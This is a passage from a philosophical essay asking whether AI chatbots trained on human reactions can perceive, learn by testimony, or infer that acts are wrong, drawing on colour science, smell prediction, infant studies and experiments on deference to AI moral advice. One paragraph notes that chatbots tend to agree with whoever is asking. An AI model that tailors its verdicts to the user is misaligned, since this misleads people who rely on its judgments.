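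Prinz's other requirement is purpose. Training a system to predict text or to produce answers that raters choose is not the same as training it to detect wrongness. But a developer could meet this requirement just by training a system with the aim of detecting wrongness, so it would be strange if this requirement mattered much.

*The Non-Arbitrary Link between Feeling and Value* objects that emotions are not like beeps. The makers of a radar detector could have used the same beep to mean that there was no radar. But it seems unnatural for a creature's feeling of disgust to present things as beautiful, and the article argues that a perceptual theory has to explain why. A system's ratings are as arbitrary as beeps. If a developer reversed the 0-to-10 scale in the training data, the system would be just as accurate and would give high numbers to innocent acts. So even if the system detects wrongness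 in Prinz's sense, it may lack whatever makes indignation a suitable way to experience wrongness.

### Photographs and paintings

In 1984 the philosopher Kendall Walton claimed that people who look at photographs of their dead relatives literally see them. *On The Epistemic Value of Photographs* sets out two of his reasons. First, a photograph depends on the scene, so it would have looked different if your ancestor had been smiling instead of frowning. Second, this dependence does not rely on anyone's beliefs. A good portrait also depends on the sitter, but only because the painter's beliefs do. A painter who mistakes a frown for a smile will paint a smile, whereas a camera records the frown whatever the photographer thinks.

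Training a model is like taking a photograph in this respect. If more raters had condemned the clerk, the model's parameters would have been different, whether or not anybody at the company noticed what the raters thought. The reactions themselves are more like paintings, because people's indignation follows what they believe the clerk did, even if a rumour has misled them, and they then decide what to post or which grade to choose. Instructions can further weaken the connection between what people feel and what they record. The annotators for Social Chemistry 101 were not reporting their own feelings, so a change in those feelings should have made no difference to the labels, while a change in the instructions might have altered them completely. A trained model is therefore something like a photograph of a very large collection of paintings, many of them made to order.

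Yetter-Chappell thinks people can see a scene through a picture even when the picture depends on its maker's beliefs. She imagines Harold, a painter who has a perfect visual memory and cannot imagine things being otherwise. He paints only what he believes is there, his beliefs are always right, and nobody can tell his paintings from photographs. His beliefs carry information about the scene as faithfully as a camera's electronics do, so she sees no reason why people could see through the camera but not through Harold.

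She seems right about Harold. But he can stand in for a camera only because he cannot embellish, flatter or guess what his customers want, and people who comment on the clerk can do all of these things. Whether they can stand in for one depends on how faithfully their beliefs and reports follow what happened, which will vary with the kind of training data. A smile caught on camera is probably closest to a photograph, since people often smile without deciding to, but it is also very ambiguous. A written comment depends much more on the writer's beliefs and intentions, but it can state that the clerk betrayed a patient. The data that don't depend on people's decisions about what to report may therefore be the least informative about right and wrong.

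### Colour instruments

A better comparison than photography may be an instrument calibrated with human responses. In 1931 the International Commission on Illumination (CIE) adopted a "standard observer", a table of numbers that describes how an average person matches colours. Broadbent's *Calculation from the original experimental data of the CIE 1931 RGB standard* reconstructs how it was made. W. D. Wright showed ten people a small square with light of a single wavelength in one half, and each person adjusted a mixture of red, green and blue light in the other half until the two matched. J. Guild had done much the same with seven people more than a year earlier. When both sets of results were put in the same units, Guild saw that they were almost identical and averaged them. Steder (2013) says the standard observer represents the average observer from a large population, but these matches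 came from seventeen people.

An instrument can apply their matches to a piece of cloth that nobody has looked at. It measures how much light the cloth reflects at each wavelength, multiplies each amount by the table's number for that wavelength, and adds up the results. For the red column the calculation is

R = P(λ₁) × r(λ₁) + P(λ₂) × r(λ₂) + …

Here P(λ) is the amount of light at wavelength λ, and r(λ) is how much red the average observer needed to match a fixed amount of light at that wavelength. The green and blue columns work the same way. If two pieces of cloth have the same three totals, they should match for the standard observer under the same viewing conditions.

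Such an instrument can correct an individual. Stockman's *Cone spectral sensitivities, colour matching functions and individual differences* reports that about 8.5% of men in the UK have some form of colour vision defect. A man with one of these may think that two reels of thread match when the instrument's totals differ, and if he is buying for a shop he should trust the instrument. It relies only on other people's matches and some arithmetic, yet it detects a difference he misses. This is the best precedent for thinking that a system built from human reactions could be more reliable than some of the people who react.

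Wright's ten observers agreed closely about single wavelengths, but not about white. When they matched a standard white light, the share of red ranged from 0.15 to 0.35 and the share of green from 0.32 to 0.54, because a yellow pigment varies from one eye to another. Wright settled on an average of 0.243 for red. Someone who needed 0.35 had made no mistake, and a standard based on the average describes other people's eyes better than theirs. Stockman notes that because of such differences, the same specified colour on a display can look different to different people. If wrongness consisted in how each person reacts, a moral instrument would have no more authority to correct a dissenter with unusual reactions than the colour standard has to correct the observer who needed 0.35.

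Averaging does not remove a mistake made in combining the data. Stockman traces a serious error in the 1931 standard, which manufacturers still use extensively to define display colours, to a curve the CIE chose in 1924 to represent the eye's sensitivity to each wavelength. Researchers could correct the error because they could measure human vision again, and the CIE has since published better functions. If they had been able to consult only the instruments, which all contained the same curve, they would have found perfect agreement.

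The instruments work on new cloth because colour matching is unusually simple. The eye has three types of cone, so three numbers are enough to specify a match. Under a wide range of conditions, matches can also be added together, so the calculation needs only multiplication and addition. Nobody has found anything like this for wrongness. Reading letters aloud is usually harmless, and so is amusing one's colleagues, but adding the two reactions doesn't predict what people feel about the clerk. If the patient had agreed to the reading, that one fact might remove the wrong. So the success of colour instruments with new samples gives us little reason to expect a model to succeed with new acts.

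### A model that predicts smells

Smell is a closer parallel in this respect, since molecules with similar structures can smell quite different. In *A principal odor map unifies diverse tasks in olfactory perception* (2023), Lee, Mayhew and colleagues trained a neural network on about 5,000 molecules from two flavour and fragrance databases, which describe each molecule with words such as "creamy" or "grassy". The network learned to predict these words from each molecule's atoms and bonds.

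Lee and colleagues then bought 400 molecules that were not in the databases and differed in structure or smell from those that were. At least 15 trained and screened panellists smelled each one twice and rated it for 55 qualities. The researchers discarded 77 molecules, mostly because they smelled too faint or because the samples were, or might be, contaminated. The network had only the structure that each molecule was supposed to have, but for 53% of the remaining 323, its prediction came closer to the panel's average than the median panellist did. An older kind of model trained on the same data did so for 41%.

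The network did best on qualities with clear structural causes, such as a garlic smell, which goes with sulphur. It did worst on musk, which at least five different classes of molecule share, and this was the only quality on which it fell outside the range of the human raters. The researchers also put together 41 groups of three molecules in which the one most similar in structure to a given molecule was not the one that smelled most like it. The network got half of these right and the older model only 19%. This is a real improvement, though random guessing would also have scored about half.

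The network shows that a system can learn from people's reactions to some objects and predict their reactions to others about as well as a typical trained person, without any contact with the objects. This doesn't require the network to smell anything. A chatbot judging the clerk is in a better position than the network in one way, because most people who are indignant at the clerk also rely only on a description.

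Lee and colleagues treated the panel's average as the truth about how a molecule smells, because no instrument measures smell reliably and the average is stable when people repeat the test. This is reasonable for smells, but it is reasonable for wrongness only if wrongness consists in people's reactions. If it doesn't, matching the average shows only that the system agrees with people.

Even the panel was sometimes wrong about the molecules. The researchers chemically analysed 50 of the samples and found that a contaminant had caused the smell in 15 of them. One sample that the panel described as buttery got its smell from diacetyl, a different substance from the one on the label. The panellists had correctly smelled what was in the container, but their ratings were misleading about the labelled molecule. Reactions to a garbled account of what the clerk did are misleading in the same way.

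### The clerk's case, link by link

The clerk's act reaches a chatbot's verdict by a longer route than the one that connects a molecule with a panellist's rating.

| Link | What has to happen | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Act to feeling | People learn what the clerk did and care enough to be indignant | A false rumour, or no concern for privacy |
| Feeling to report | They write or click something that expresses the indignation | Politeness, a wish to seem funny, silence |
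| Report to label | The developer turns the report into a training target | Instructions that ask for something else, or an average that hides a split |
| Label to parameters | Training fits the model to the target | The model fits an accidental pattern, such as the tone of the stories that people condemn |
| Parameters to verdict | The model responds to the features of the description that matter | Wording that resembles a different kind of story |

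A system that learns through long chains does not have to be less reliable than a single person, because it can combine many chains. If each person's ratings have a correlation of 0.5 with wrongness and everyone's errors are independent, the average of 15 people's ratings will have a correlation of about 0.91, since most of the errors cancel out. But if all 15 heard the same rumour, their errors will be biased in the same direction and averaging will not remove them. Much of what people write about a scandal is a response to what others have written, so the assumption of independence is often far from true.

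Wedgwood's objection to Johnston, that wrongness doesn't cause anything, is less troublesome for a view based on dependence. If the clerk's act had not been wrong, the facts would have been different. For example, the patient might have asked for the reading, or the letters might have come from a published novel. People who knew those facts would not have been indignant, so the labels would have changed, and so would the verdict. The verdict can therefore depend on the wrongness even if the wrongness causes nothing. But this requires that people's indignation respond to the facts that make the act wrong, which the sceptic about emotions disputes.

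### Cases nobody has reacted to

Suppose a hospital porter secretly records a patient snoring and uses the recording as a ringtone. If nobody has written about the act or rated it, the system has no human reaction to it to pass on. If the system labels the act wrong, it is generalising from reactions to other acts. The comparison with seeing through a phone or a photograph then fails, because a photograph shows only what was in front of the camera.

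I don't think this objection to calling the system a relay can be answered, but it is weaker against calling the system a detector. A colour instrument also generalises when it measures new cloth, and it still measures that cloth. Similarly, the system can count as a detector if its verdict depends on the new act. If the user adds that the patient made the recording as a joke and sent it to the porter, the verdict should change, and for the right reason.

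Researchers can test this. Schröder and colleagues in effect did so with their reworded scenarios. GPT-4 responded more to what a story resembled than to what happened in it, though later models may well do better.

The philosopher Peter Railton's work on emotion also suggests a reply to the objection that the chatbot is only generalising. Railton thinks of human feeling as a flexible learning system. People acquire their feelings from experience, adjust them when things turn out better or worse than expected, and extend them to new situations. Someone who hears about the porter for the first time is also responding to a new case with dispositions shaped by old ones. If her indignation can still make her aware of a wrong, the fact that the chatbot generalises does not by itself show that it is unaware of one.

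The reply succeeds as far as it goes, but she and the model have learned from different things. She has been embarrassed and has hurt people, and she has seen what that did to them. If humiliation is bad, it has corrected her feelings directly. A language model's training corrects it only when it fails to match what people wrote or chose, so if everyone in the record is complacent about some harm, training won't correct a model that matches them. The contrast is not complete, because children also learn from their parents' frowns and may absorb a prejudice that way. But a child who learned that teasing is harmless can find out otherwise by being teased.

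Hutton (2024), in *Emotion-enriched moral perception*, explains that whether a response supports a moral belief can depend on what shaped it. He defends the view that emotions sometimes alter perception itself, so that a person literally sees an act as wrong. His example is George Orwell, who wrote that he first saw the wrongness of an execution when the condemned man stepped aside to avoid a puddle. Hutton contrasts this with Julia, who believes, through bad reasoning, that homosexuality is wrong. Because of this belief, a kiss between two men looks wrong to her. That experience gives her no new grounds for thinking the kiss wrong, because everything moral in it came from a belief that had no good grounds.

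Hutton argues that emotions can do better, because a person can have a justified emotion without already having a justified moral belief. The person needs some plain information about the situation and a fitting response to it. But a perception shaped by emotion can justify a belief only if the emotion was itself justified.

Something similar should hold for a trained system. Its training data include reactions like Orwell's and Julia's, and training adjusts the model to both. When a verdict about the porter draws on people's fitting indignation at similar intrusions, it inherits some of their standing. When a verdict draws on reactions like Julia's, it is no better than hers, however consistently the system extends it to new cases. The system cannot tell the two kinds of verdict apart by how well they fit the data. A person in Julia's position might notice that she has no good reason for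 her belief, and so might a system that can examine reasons, but neither would then be relying on the appearance of wrongness alone.

### Dependence and experience

To count as perception, a response should, among other things, change when its object changes in ways that matter, and it should not be right merely by luck. A chatbot can partly meet these conditions. Its verdict can depend on the facts of a new case, and if it was trained on the reactions of people who were mostly responding to what made acts right or wrong, its correct verdicts will not be accidental. How far it meets the conditions is an empirical question and will differ between models and kinds of case. It can meet them even though its responses are learned and depend on people's beliefs. But it fails Walton's stricter test for photographs, because the acts in its training data affect its verdicts through people's beliefs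 and choices.

The case for second-hand perception is much weaker on the conditions that concern experience. Yetter-Chappell replaces the eyes, the light and the intermediaries, but she always leaves someone at the end who has a visual experience. She describes seeing a hawk as ending with a conscious awareness of the hawk. The argument from instruments therefore gives no reason to think that anything is seen without that experience, and a chatbot may well lack it. If a chatbot has no feelings, the clerk's act does not seem wrong to it as it does to an indignant hearer, so it has no appearance of wrongness to take at face value. On the perceptual theory, that appearance is the perception of value. Whether a being without it could still appreciate value fully is a further question.

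When a chatbot calls an act wrong, its users do not perceive the wrongness through it the way people see things through a camera, which itself sees nothing. A photograph gives the viewer a visual experience of the person in it, but the word "wrong" on a screen does not make an act seem wrong. The word is more like the beep of a radar detector, which alerts a driver to radar without letting him perceive it. A chatbot could instead describe what the clerk did so vividly that the user becomes indignant. If indignation is perception, the user would then perceive the wrongness, but through their own emotion, with the chatbot supplying the facts.

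## Is the system's position like that of someone who has been told?

People know most of what they know about distant places and past events because somebody told them. Philosophers call this testimony, and in moral testimony someone learns that an act is right or wrong from a person who says so. A chatbot that perceives nothing might still know in this way that the clerk did wrong. The comparison with testimony has to hold both when people's reactions shape the system and later when the system gives a user its verdict, and it may hold in only one of these cases.

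### What a face can tell an infant

Some of the reactions used to train AI systems are statements, but many are not. A person who smiles in front of a camera is not thereby claiming that something is good. Yet people learn from such displays from a young age.

Sorce and colleagues (1985), in *Maternal Emotional Signaling*, placed one-year-olds on a "visual cliff", a surface with an apparent drop under safety glass. The drop looked 30 centimetres deep, according to *Decisions at the Brink* (Karasik, Tamis-LeMonda and Adolph, 2016). Each infant's mother stood on the far side with either a happy or a fearful expression. Of the infants who saw a happy face, 74% crossed, and none of the 17 who saw a fearful face did. Psychologists call this social referencing, which means using another person's reaction to decide how to act in an unclear situation.

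This well-known result has weaknesses. Karasik and colleagues point out that 11 of the 17 infants who saw fear went over the edge before turning back, so they would have fallen without the glass. Most infants did not look at their mothers before setting out, and the researchers lost 40% of the infants in each condition from the sample. Later experiments used real slopes, with an adult ready to catch the child. Experienced 18-month-old walkers went down safe slopes and refused dangerous ones whatever their mothers urged, and followed their mothers' advice only on slopes at the limit of their ability. In slippery Teflon-soled shoes, they followed it on gentle slopes too.

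The infants seem to treat a reaction as evidence about the slope and weigh it against what they can see. But the mothers in the slope experiments could speak and gesture, so these results don't show the effect of facial expressions alone. Most research on how parents pass on fear has the same limitation. *Parent to Offspring Fear Transmission via Modeling in Early Life*, a review of 23 studies, found only five that used non-verbal signals without words such as "this is scary, right?"

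A mother's frightened face can inform her infant that a floor is dangerous, even though she has asserted nothing. If the floor turns out to be safe, her fear was misplaced, but she has not said anything false. If she asserts that the floor is dangerous, she takes responsibility for the claim being true, so a hearer can ask how she knows and blame her if she was careless. The mothers in the 1985 study fell somewhere between these cases because they were posing. They had no fear to express, but they intended to communicate.

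Reactions to the clerk vary in the same way. A commenter who writes "that's disgusting" expresses a feeling and makes a claim. A commenter who votes that the clerk was in the wrong makes a claim but may feel little, and someone who only keeps watching a video about the case makes no claim.

Even the plain claims do not affect a model in training the way they would affect a hearer. Someone who hears that the clerk did wrong takes the statement as a reason to believe it, and may discount it if the speaker is a known joker. Pretraining only makes the model better at predicting that people will write such claims. If a forum were full of jokers who praised the clerk, the model would learn to predict praise. Training on verdicts, as with Delphi, is closer to teaching, because it moves the system's own verdict towards the one the annotator chose. But a pupil can wonder whether the teacher is right,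 whereas the training program fits whatever labels the developer supplies.

### Ten thousand comments and no speaker

Each person who comments on the clerk vouches for that comment. No one vouches for what a system makes of ten thousand of them.

Groups can tell people things, so the group might be the speaker. On one account of group testimony, a group says something when most of its members say it. This works for common opinions. Thousands of people must have written, in some form, that nobody should read out other people's private letters, and a system that repeats this is passing on what they said. The account doesn't work for the rating of 6.2, which none of the hundred raters gave, or for the porter with the ringtone, because no member of the group has said anything about him.

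A group can also speak through someone with the authority to represent it. A hospital's press officer can announce the board's view even if two directors disagree with it and the press officer has no opinion. But the people who wrote about the clerk online never appointed a representative. Paid raters agree to let a company use their choices, but that agreement doesn't authorize the company to speak for them about right and wrong.

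The developer is a better candidate, since it chooses the data, writes the instructions for raters and releases the system. It could take responsibility for the system's verdicts as an encyclopedia's editor does for the entries. But the developer would then be telling users that the porter did wrong without ever having heard of him, whereas an editor can have someone read each entry before it is published.

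On the accounts considered here, nobody tells the system that the clerk or the porter did wrong in the way one person tells another. This may matter less than it seems, because a person can rely on other people's views without hearing from them. Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, defines deference as forming and keeping a belief on the basis of someone's believing it. He imagines a future brain scanner that reveals what another person thinks. Someone who adopted a moral belief from the scanner would be deferring, although no one had spoken. A system trained on ratings is more like the scanner's user than like a listener, at least if the system has beliefs and the ratings report what people believe. The dispute about moral testimony is largely about what someone who defers gains and fails to gain, so it applies here even without a speaker.

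### Knowing without understanding

*Moral Testimony* (Fletcher 2016) begins with a man on his way to a boxing match. A friend tells him that the stadium is on 21st Street, and he heads there. If she also tells him that watching boxing is morally wrong, and he goes back to his hotel on her word alone, something seems amiss.

Fletcher limits the puzzle to people who rely only on a bare verdict. If the friend had described the injuries that boxers suffer, the hearer could have drawn his own moral conclusion. Even a bare verdict can be evidence about the facts. Someone who knows that a friend objects to eating fish only if fish feel pain can infer, when the friend calls it wrong, that fish probably do. In a pure case the hearer has no such help, as when a ward sister says "one of our clerks did something wrong" and then has to take a call, and her listener believes her with no idea what the clerk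 did.

According to Fletcher, Sarah McGrath thinks that the oddness of such cases counts somewhat against moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts. If there were such facts, some people would presumably know more of them than others, and asking these people about right and wrong should be as ordinary as asking for directions. Much of the debate since then has been about other ways to explain the oddness. The puzzle arises between friends too, so people's unease about taking moral verdicts from a machine may not be due to its being a machine.

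Alison Hills's explanation is that moral testimony can give knowledge but not understanding. Howell sets out the abilities that Hills thinks understanding involves. Someone who understands why the clerk did wrong can follow another person's explanation and give one in her own words. She can infer the verdict from the facts, and reach the right verdict about a similar act when the facts are slightly different. Given either verdict, she can supply the reason for it. The ward sister's listener can do almost none of this. He knows that the clerk did wrong, if the sister does, but he would not recognise the same wrong if he saw it.

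By this test, a chatbot often does better than the listener. Asked about the clerk, a current chatbot will usually explain that the letters were private and that the patient had not agreed, and it can apply the point to the porter. Its training included many reasons as well as verdicts. But Hills requires a correct explanation and the ability to apply it to similar cases, and when Schröder and colleagues reworded scenarios, GPT-4, at least, could miss a small change that mattered. A model that passed the test reliably would have more than a person gets from being told only the verdict.

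### Google Morals

Howell doubts that a lack of understanding is the whole problem. He imagines an app called Google Morals that answers moral questions as reliably as Google Maps gives directions. Most people, Howell included, feel that something is wrong with getting moral beliefs from it.

One explanation of why moral deference seems odd is that it's hard to tell who is a moral expert. Howell replies that it is also hard to tell who the best physicists are, yet laypeople rightly defer to them. He also describes a man with moral amnesia, who has forgotten his values and learns that he used to think abortion was wrong. It would be strange for the man to readopt the belief for that reason alone, even though he has no special reason to distrust his former self. If he had forgotten his wife's name, it would be sensible for him to trust what he used to believe.

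Howell also points out that deference is more troubling on some questions than on others. One of the clerk's colleagues might rely on the app to learn whether the patient had agreed to the reading, which is a question of fact. Another might care about both privacy and cheering up tired staff, and ask which should take priority. A third might ask whether privacy matters at all. Howell finds the third colleague's reliance the most worrying, because he would be getting from the app a value he did not already hold. If an AI system defers to people at all, it is in the third colleague's position, since it brought no values of its own to its training.

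Howell's character Urkel is even more like a chatbot. Urkel knows moral theory thoroughly but has no moral intuitions, so nothing ever strikes him as wrong. He asks the app whether causing unnecessary pain is bad, learns that it is, and skillfully works out the consequences. He can explain his verdicts as well as anyone, so by Hills's test he understands them. Howell still considers him seriously deficient and thinks better of Ursula, who explains herself poorly but reliably does the right thing and feels as she should.

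Howell's explanation is that beliefs acquired by deference are cut off from a person's character. A kind person is disposed to notice suffering, to feel for those who suffer and to act on that feeling. Someone who laughed at the letters and then learned from the app that the clerk did wrong would have a true belief, but he would probably laugh again the next time. This plausibly explains what is wrong with him. It is less clearly a criticism of the app, or of a chatbot like Urkel, as a source of moral information, since a bad character does not make someone's conclusions false. On Howell's account, the problem mainly affects people who use the system in place of their own moral responses.

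### The feeling that stays behind

Fletcher thinks the understanding account also misses something psychological. "It's wrong to watch boxing. Ruth told me" sounds like a joke, and "This painting is beautiful. Ruth told me" sounds similarly odd, though the second doesn't involve anyone's moral worth. His explanation is that feelings such as indignation and admiration are at least difficult to acquire from someone's word alone.

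He gives three reasons why being told that something merits a feeling usually doesn't make people feel it. First, people respond emotionally to particular features of an act or a person, and a bare verdict does not supply any. If you hear only that Colin is admirable, you may believe it, but you won't admire him, because you don't know what there is to admire. Second, people normally think the object calls for what they feel, which makes their feelings hard to dislodge. Third, people have limited rational control over their feelings. A food critic who assures you that a dish is delicious will not end your disgust at it, even if you accept that the critic knows best.

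Whether the ward sister's listener can judge that the clerk did wrong depends on what a moral judgment is. If it consists at least partly of a feeling, the listener can hardly make that judgment, whatever he says. If it is a belief that indignation would be fitting, he can have the belief, but it won't match his feelings. Fletcher argues that even a realist can accept this second account and so explain why deference seems odd without giving up moral facts.

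This applies more fully to a system without feelings than to any human hearer. On the account that builds feeling into moral judgment, the system makes no moral judgments, though it may predict them very well. On the other account, it could believe that indignation at the clerk would be fitting, but all its moral beliefs would lack the feeling they refer to. Fletcher treats this mismatch as a fault because a person can feel indignation, and his feelings ought to match his beliefs. It is not clear that the mismatch would be a fault in something that cannot feel.

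His claim is about bare statements, and the 1985 infant study suggests that displays of emotion may do more. A mother's fearful face may have frightened the infants, not just shown them that fear was appropriate. But the study recorded whether they crossed, not what they felt. The infants could also see the drop, so they had something besides her face to react to.

### In defence of deferring

Sliwa (2012) argues that moral testimony is no more problematic than any other kind. On this view, if the ward sister is reliable, her listener can learn from her that the clerk did wrong, just as he can learn from her when the clinic opens. David Enoch argues that if the listener reasonably thinks the sister is better placed to judge but relies on his own judgment anyway, he is being reckless with the people who would suffer from a mistake. Sreenivasen (2023) holds that there is nothing at all wrong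 with taking advice from someone who knows what is right when you don't, and that people often should take it.

*testimony and moral understanding* (2013), a blog post on Hills's view, accepts that testimony gives knowledge but not understanding, and that understanding is better. But it does not follow that relying on testimony is bad, or that people would understand more if they ignored reliable advice. Refusing to believe the sister would not show someone what was wrong with the clerk's conduct.

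The two sides agree on more than their labels suggest. Howell accepts that a person who cannot work out the answer without a substantial burden should almost always defer, and he thinks only that it would have been better not to need to. Defenders of moral deference can agree that the listener would be better off with understanding and the appropriate feeling. The two sides still disagree about whether lacking that feeling or understanding is a special defect of moral deference or is to be expected of any second-hand belief. Fletcher's parallel with beauty makes it hard to explain the oddness of moral deference by second-hand belief in general, since nobody finds it odd to take someone's word for a street address.

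### When the speaker is a machine

The second link runs from the system to the user, and here, at least, the system looks like a speaker. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, notes that most accounts of testimony require the speaker to intend to communicate. Bell presumes that today's AI systems have no intentions, but allows that nobody can be certain. If that's right, then on most accounts a chatbot that produces the sentence "the clerk did wrong" hasn't told anyone anything.

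A user might instead rely on the chatbot as people rely on a thermometer. Philosophers often distinguish trust, which holds between persons, from mere reliance, which doesn't require another person. Treating the chatbot as an instrument avoids the problem of intentions, but it suits a bare verdict better than a conversation, because a thermometer doesn't offer reasons or change its reading when the user protests.

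According to Bell, others have adjusted the concepts to fit AI. Ori Freiman coined the term "AI-testimony" for outputs that resemble testimony, and Rico Hauswald redefined epistemic authority, the standing of a source that knows better than its audience, so that an AI system can have it. Bell objects that new definitions do little to settle practical questions, such as when a user should defer to the system.

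Bell proposes treating the system as if it were a human testifier in order to answer a particular question, much as scientists use a model that resembles its target in some respects. A user deciding how far to rely on a chatbot's view of the clerk could picture a very well-read stranger who has never met anyone involved, knows the story only from her, and tends to agree with whoever is asking, as chatbots are known to do. She would be wise to tell such a stranger the story neutrally, or from the patient's side. The analogy does not extend to responsibility, since the user could reproach the stranger for a careless answer, but not the chatbot.

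Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, describe a way to learn from a source that need not be sincere or even have beliefs. They start from Paul Grice's distinction between telling and showing. Rahij can tell Sonja that it is raining, or he can point out of the window. If he points, she relies on her own eyes. In another example, Rahij jokes that Sonja has botched the statistics in her paper. She knows that he hasn't read it, but the joke makes her think again, and she finds a mistake.

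A chatbot can likewise point out that the patient was dying and could not object, and the user may then see for herself why the clerk did wrong. She still relies on the chatbot if it supplies facts that she can't check. Not everyone would count passing on reasons as testimony. Jones and Schroeter (2014), in *Co-deliberation, Joint Decision, and Testimony about Reasons*, report Tobias Steinig's view that a person who does this is arguing or instructing. Either way, the user gets at least some of the understanding that Hills wants, provided that she thinks about the reasons.

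### Do people weigh the reasons?

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, ran three studies in the UK on how people respond to moral advice from AI. The dilemmas were everyday ones. In one, a man has promised his old laptop to his uncle for $200 and then finds that he could get $300 online. Participants answered on a scale from −50, the self-interested option, to 50, the altruistic one. GPT-4o had written the advice beforehand.

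In the first study, 189 people read six dilemmas with advice that either always favoured self-interest or always favoured altruism. The researchers attributed the advice either to ChatGPT or to Frederick Shields, a fictitious philosopher with a PhD. Answers were about 13 points more self-interested after self-interested advice than after altruistic advice. The supposed author made no detectable difference, although people rated the philosopher as more reliable.

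In the second study, 490 people answered a dilemma, tried a chatbot called AdviceAI, and answered the dilemma again after seeing its advice. For half of them, the researchers had instructed the chatbot to be useless. For example, it suggested that someone with lazy teammates try daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. These participants rated its quality at −33 on average, while those with the good version rated it at 38. Yet both groups saw the same advice on the dilemma, and it persuaded them about equally. Across the study, answers moved by 18.5 points on average.

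So people were not deferring to a source because it had earned their trust. The third study, with 663 people, tested whether people were persuaded by the reasons instead. In every condition, AdviceAI was competent and recommended the self-interested option. Some participants saw sensible reasons for it, some saw only the recommendation followed by a neutral restatement of the dilemma, and others saw absurd reasons, such as that laptops might become sentient and feel undervalued at $200.

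The recommendation without reasons moved answers 6.9 points towards self-interest, and the absurd reasons moved them 6.9 points the other way. Advice with sensible reasons did not move answers significantly more than advice with none. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to each piece of advice as long as it seems good enough. They add that Krügel and colleagues independently found that a short justification did not make ChatGPT's advice more persuasive in a dilemma about sacrificing someone.

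The experiments support that conclusion, but less firmly than the title suggests. Answers moved an average of 8.4 points across the groups that saw sensible reasons and those that saw none. Since the groups were almost equal in size, those who saw sensible reasons must have moved about 10 points, or three more than those who saw none. The researchers had planned for enough participants to detect a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation in the final answers, which is nearly 9 points on this scale, so they could easily have missed a modest effect of good reasons.

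A change of mind without stated reasons also doesn't have to be deference. The neutral restatement reminded people that they could sell the laptop for $300, and some may have reconsidered and thought of the obvious reason to sell at that price on their own. Participants largely denied that AdviceAI had affected their answers, but their reports are a poor guide, because they had also rated sources as unreliable and then followed them.

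Even on the more generous reading, the participants' scrutiny was light. It was enough to rule out sentient laptops, but it would be much less likely to catch a well-written verdict based on a prejudice common in the training data, because the reasons given for it would probably sound sensible to most readers.

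## Does the system only infer wrongness from how people react?

A traveller who sees everyone on a beach running inland can conclude that something dangerous is coming. She has not seen the danger, and nobody has told her about it. She treats the crowd's fear as evidence. An AI system, or a person using one, could treat indignation the same way:

1. People react with indignation to acts like the clerk's.
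2. What people react to with indignation is usually wrong.
3. So what the clerk did is probably wrong.

A survey could establish the first line, but the third line is about the act itself. The second line is a bridge premise, a claim that links facts about reactions to facts about value. Without it, the argument shows only that what the clerk did was unpopular.

The strength of the premise depends on what moral value is. If an act is wrong for a group whenever the group is disposed to disapprove of it, as on Prinz's view, the premise is close to a definition. If wrongness is independent of reactions, the premise is a claim about people's reliability and may be true of only some people. For Delphi, it would have to be true of the crowdworkers. According to *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Fraser and colleagues suggest that Delphi's principles fit liberal Western views,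 which put autonomy ahead of community and divinity. Someone who puts community first therefore has reason to doubt that the crowdworkers are reliable.

### Who supplies the bridge premise?

The traveller has her own bridge premise, because she knows that crowds rarely run for nothing. Delphi did not need one, because its designers had it answer that an act was wrong, not that people would call it wrong. By choosing that wording, they assumed the second line of the argument.

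Researchers sometimes assume by definition that moral judgments are about social approval. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) asks models three questions about an observer who could report something: whether reporting it would be morally right, whether people do report it, and whether the model would. The study treats an answer to the first question as a judgment about what society approves or disapproves of. That is reasonable in psychology, where social approval is the subject of study, but it leaves no room for an act that is wrong even though society approves of it.

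A chatbot can state a bridge premise if asked, probably with sensible qualifications, but it may not use that premise to reach its verdict on the clerk. A child who has learned to call robins birds doesn't work out what her parents would say each time she sees one. Similarly, a trained model may go straight from a description to the word "wrong" without estimating anyone's indignation, in which case it infers nothing from reactions. The user still has no reason to think a verdict learned from people's reactions is true unless she accepts the bridge premise, which she will usually do without noticing.

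### How strong is the evidence?

Suppose that half of all acts are wrong, and that people become indignant at 80% of wrong acts and 30% of innocent ones. Out of 200 acts, 80 of the 100 wrong ones and 30 of the 100 innocent ones cause indignation. One indignant reaction therefore raises the probability that an act is wrong from 0.5 to 80/110, or about 0.73.

With several reactions it is easier to work with odds. Each independent indignant reaction multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.67:

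odds after n reactions = odds before × (0.8 / 0.3)ⁿ

Three independent reactions turn even odds into about 19 to 1, a probability of 0.95. But if two of the three people saw only the first person's post and would have echoed whatever it said, their reactions add no evidence, and the probability stays at 0.73, where it was after the first reaction.

| What the system has to go on | If half of all acts are wrong | If one act in ten is wrong |
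|---|---|---|
| One indignant reaction | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| Three independent indignant reactions | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Three indignant reactions with one source | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| One person who hears and is not indignant | 0.22 | 0.03 |

The last column shows how much depends on the starting odds. Most things people do are innocent, but acts described on a forum for moral disputes are not a random sample, so the right starting odds for one source of training data may be quite wrong for another.

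Assuming that reactions are independent can produce absurd results when many people react. If 60 out of 100 people were indignant at the clerk and every reaction were independent, the odds would be about 6,000 to 1 that the clerk did wrong. If 50 were indignant, the odds would be about 800,000 to 1 that the clerk did nothing wrong. A difference of ten people should not change anyone's confidence that much. The calculation assumes that every wrong act angers about 80 people in 100 and every innocent act about 30, so it treats any result in between as very unlikely. In practice, acts vary in how many people they anger and reactions are rarely independent, so 100 reactions provide far less evidence than the calculation assumes.

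### Where the 80% and the 30% could come from

The obvious way to find these two numbers is to count how often people become indignant at acts known to be wrong and at acts known to be innocent. But someone who could already sort acts this way would have less need to infer wrongness from people's reactions.

In practice, researchers usually let people do the sorting. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, note that most studies of models' moral competence compare the models with a "ground truth", despite philosophical arguments that there can't be one because reasonable people disagree about morality. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, describe a benchmark that relies on human-written scoring guides for 1,000 cases. If the answer key comes from people, the 80% measures how often one person's indignation agrees with those people's verdicts.

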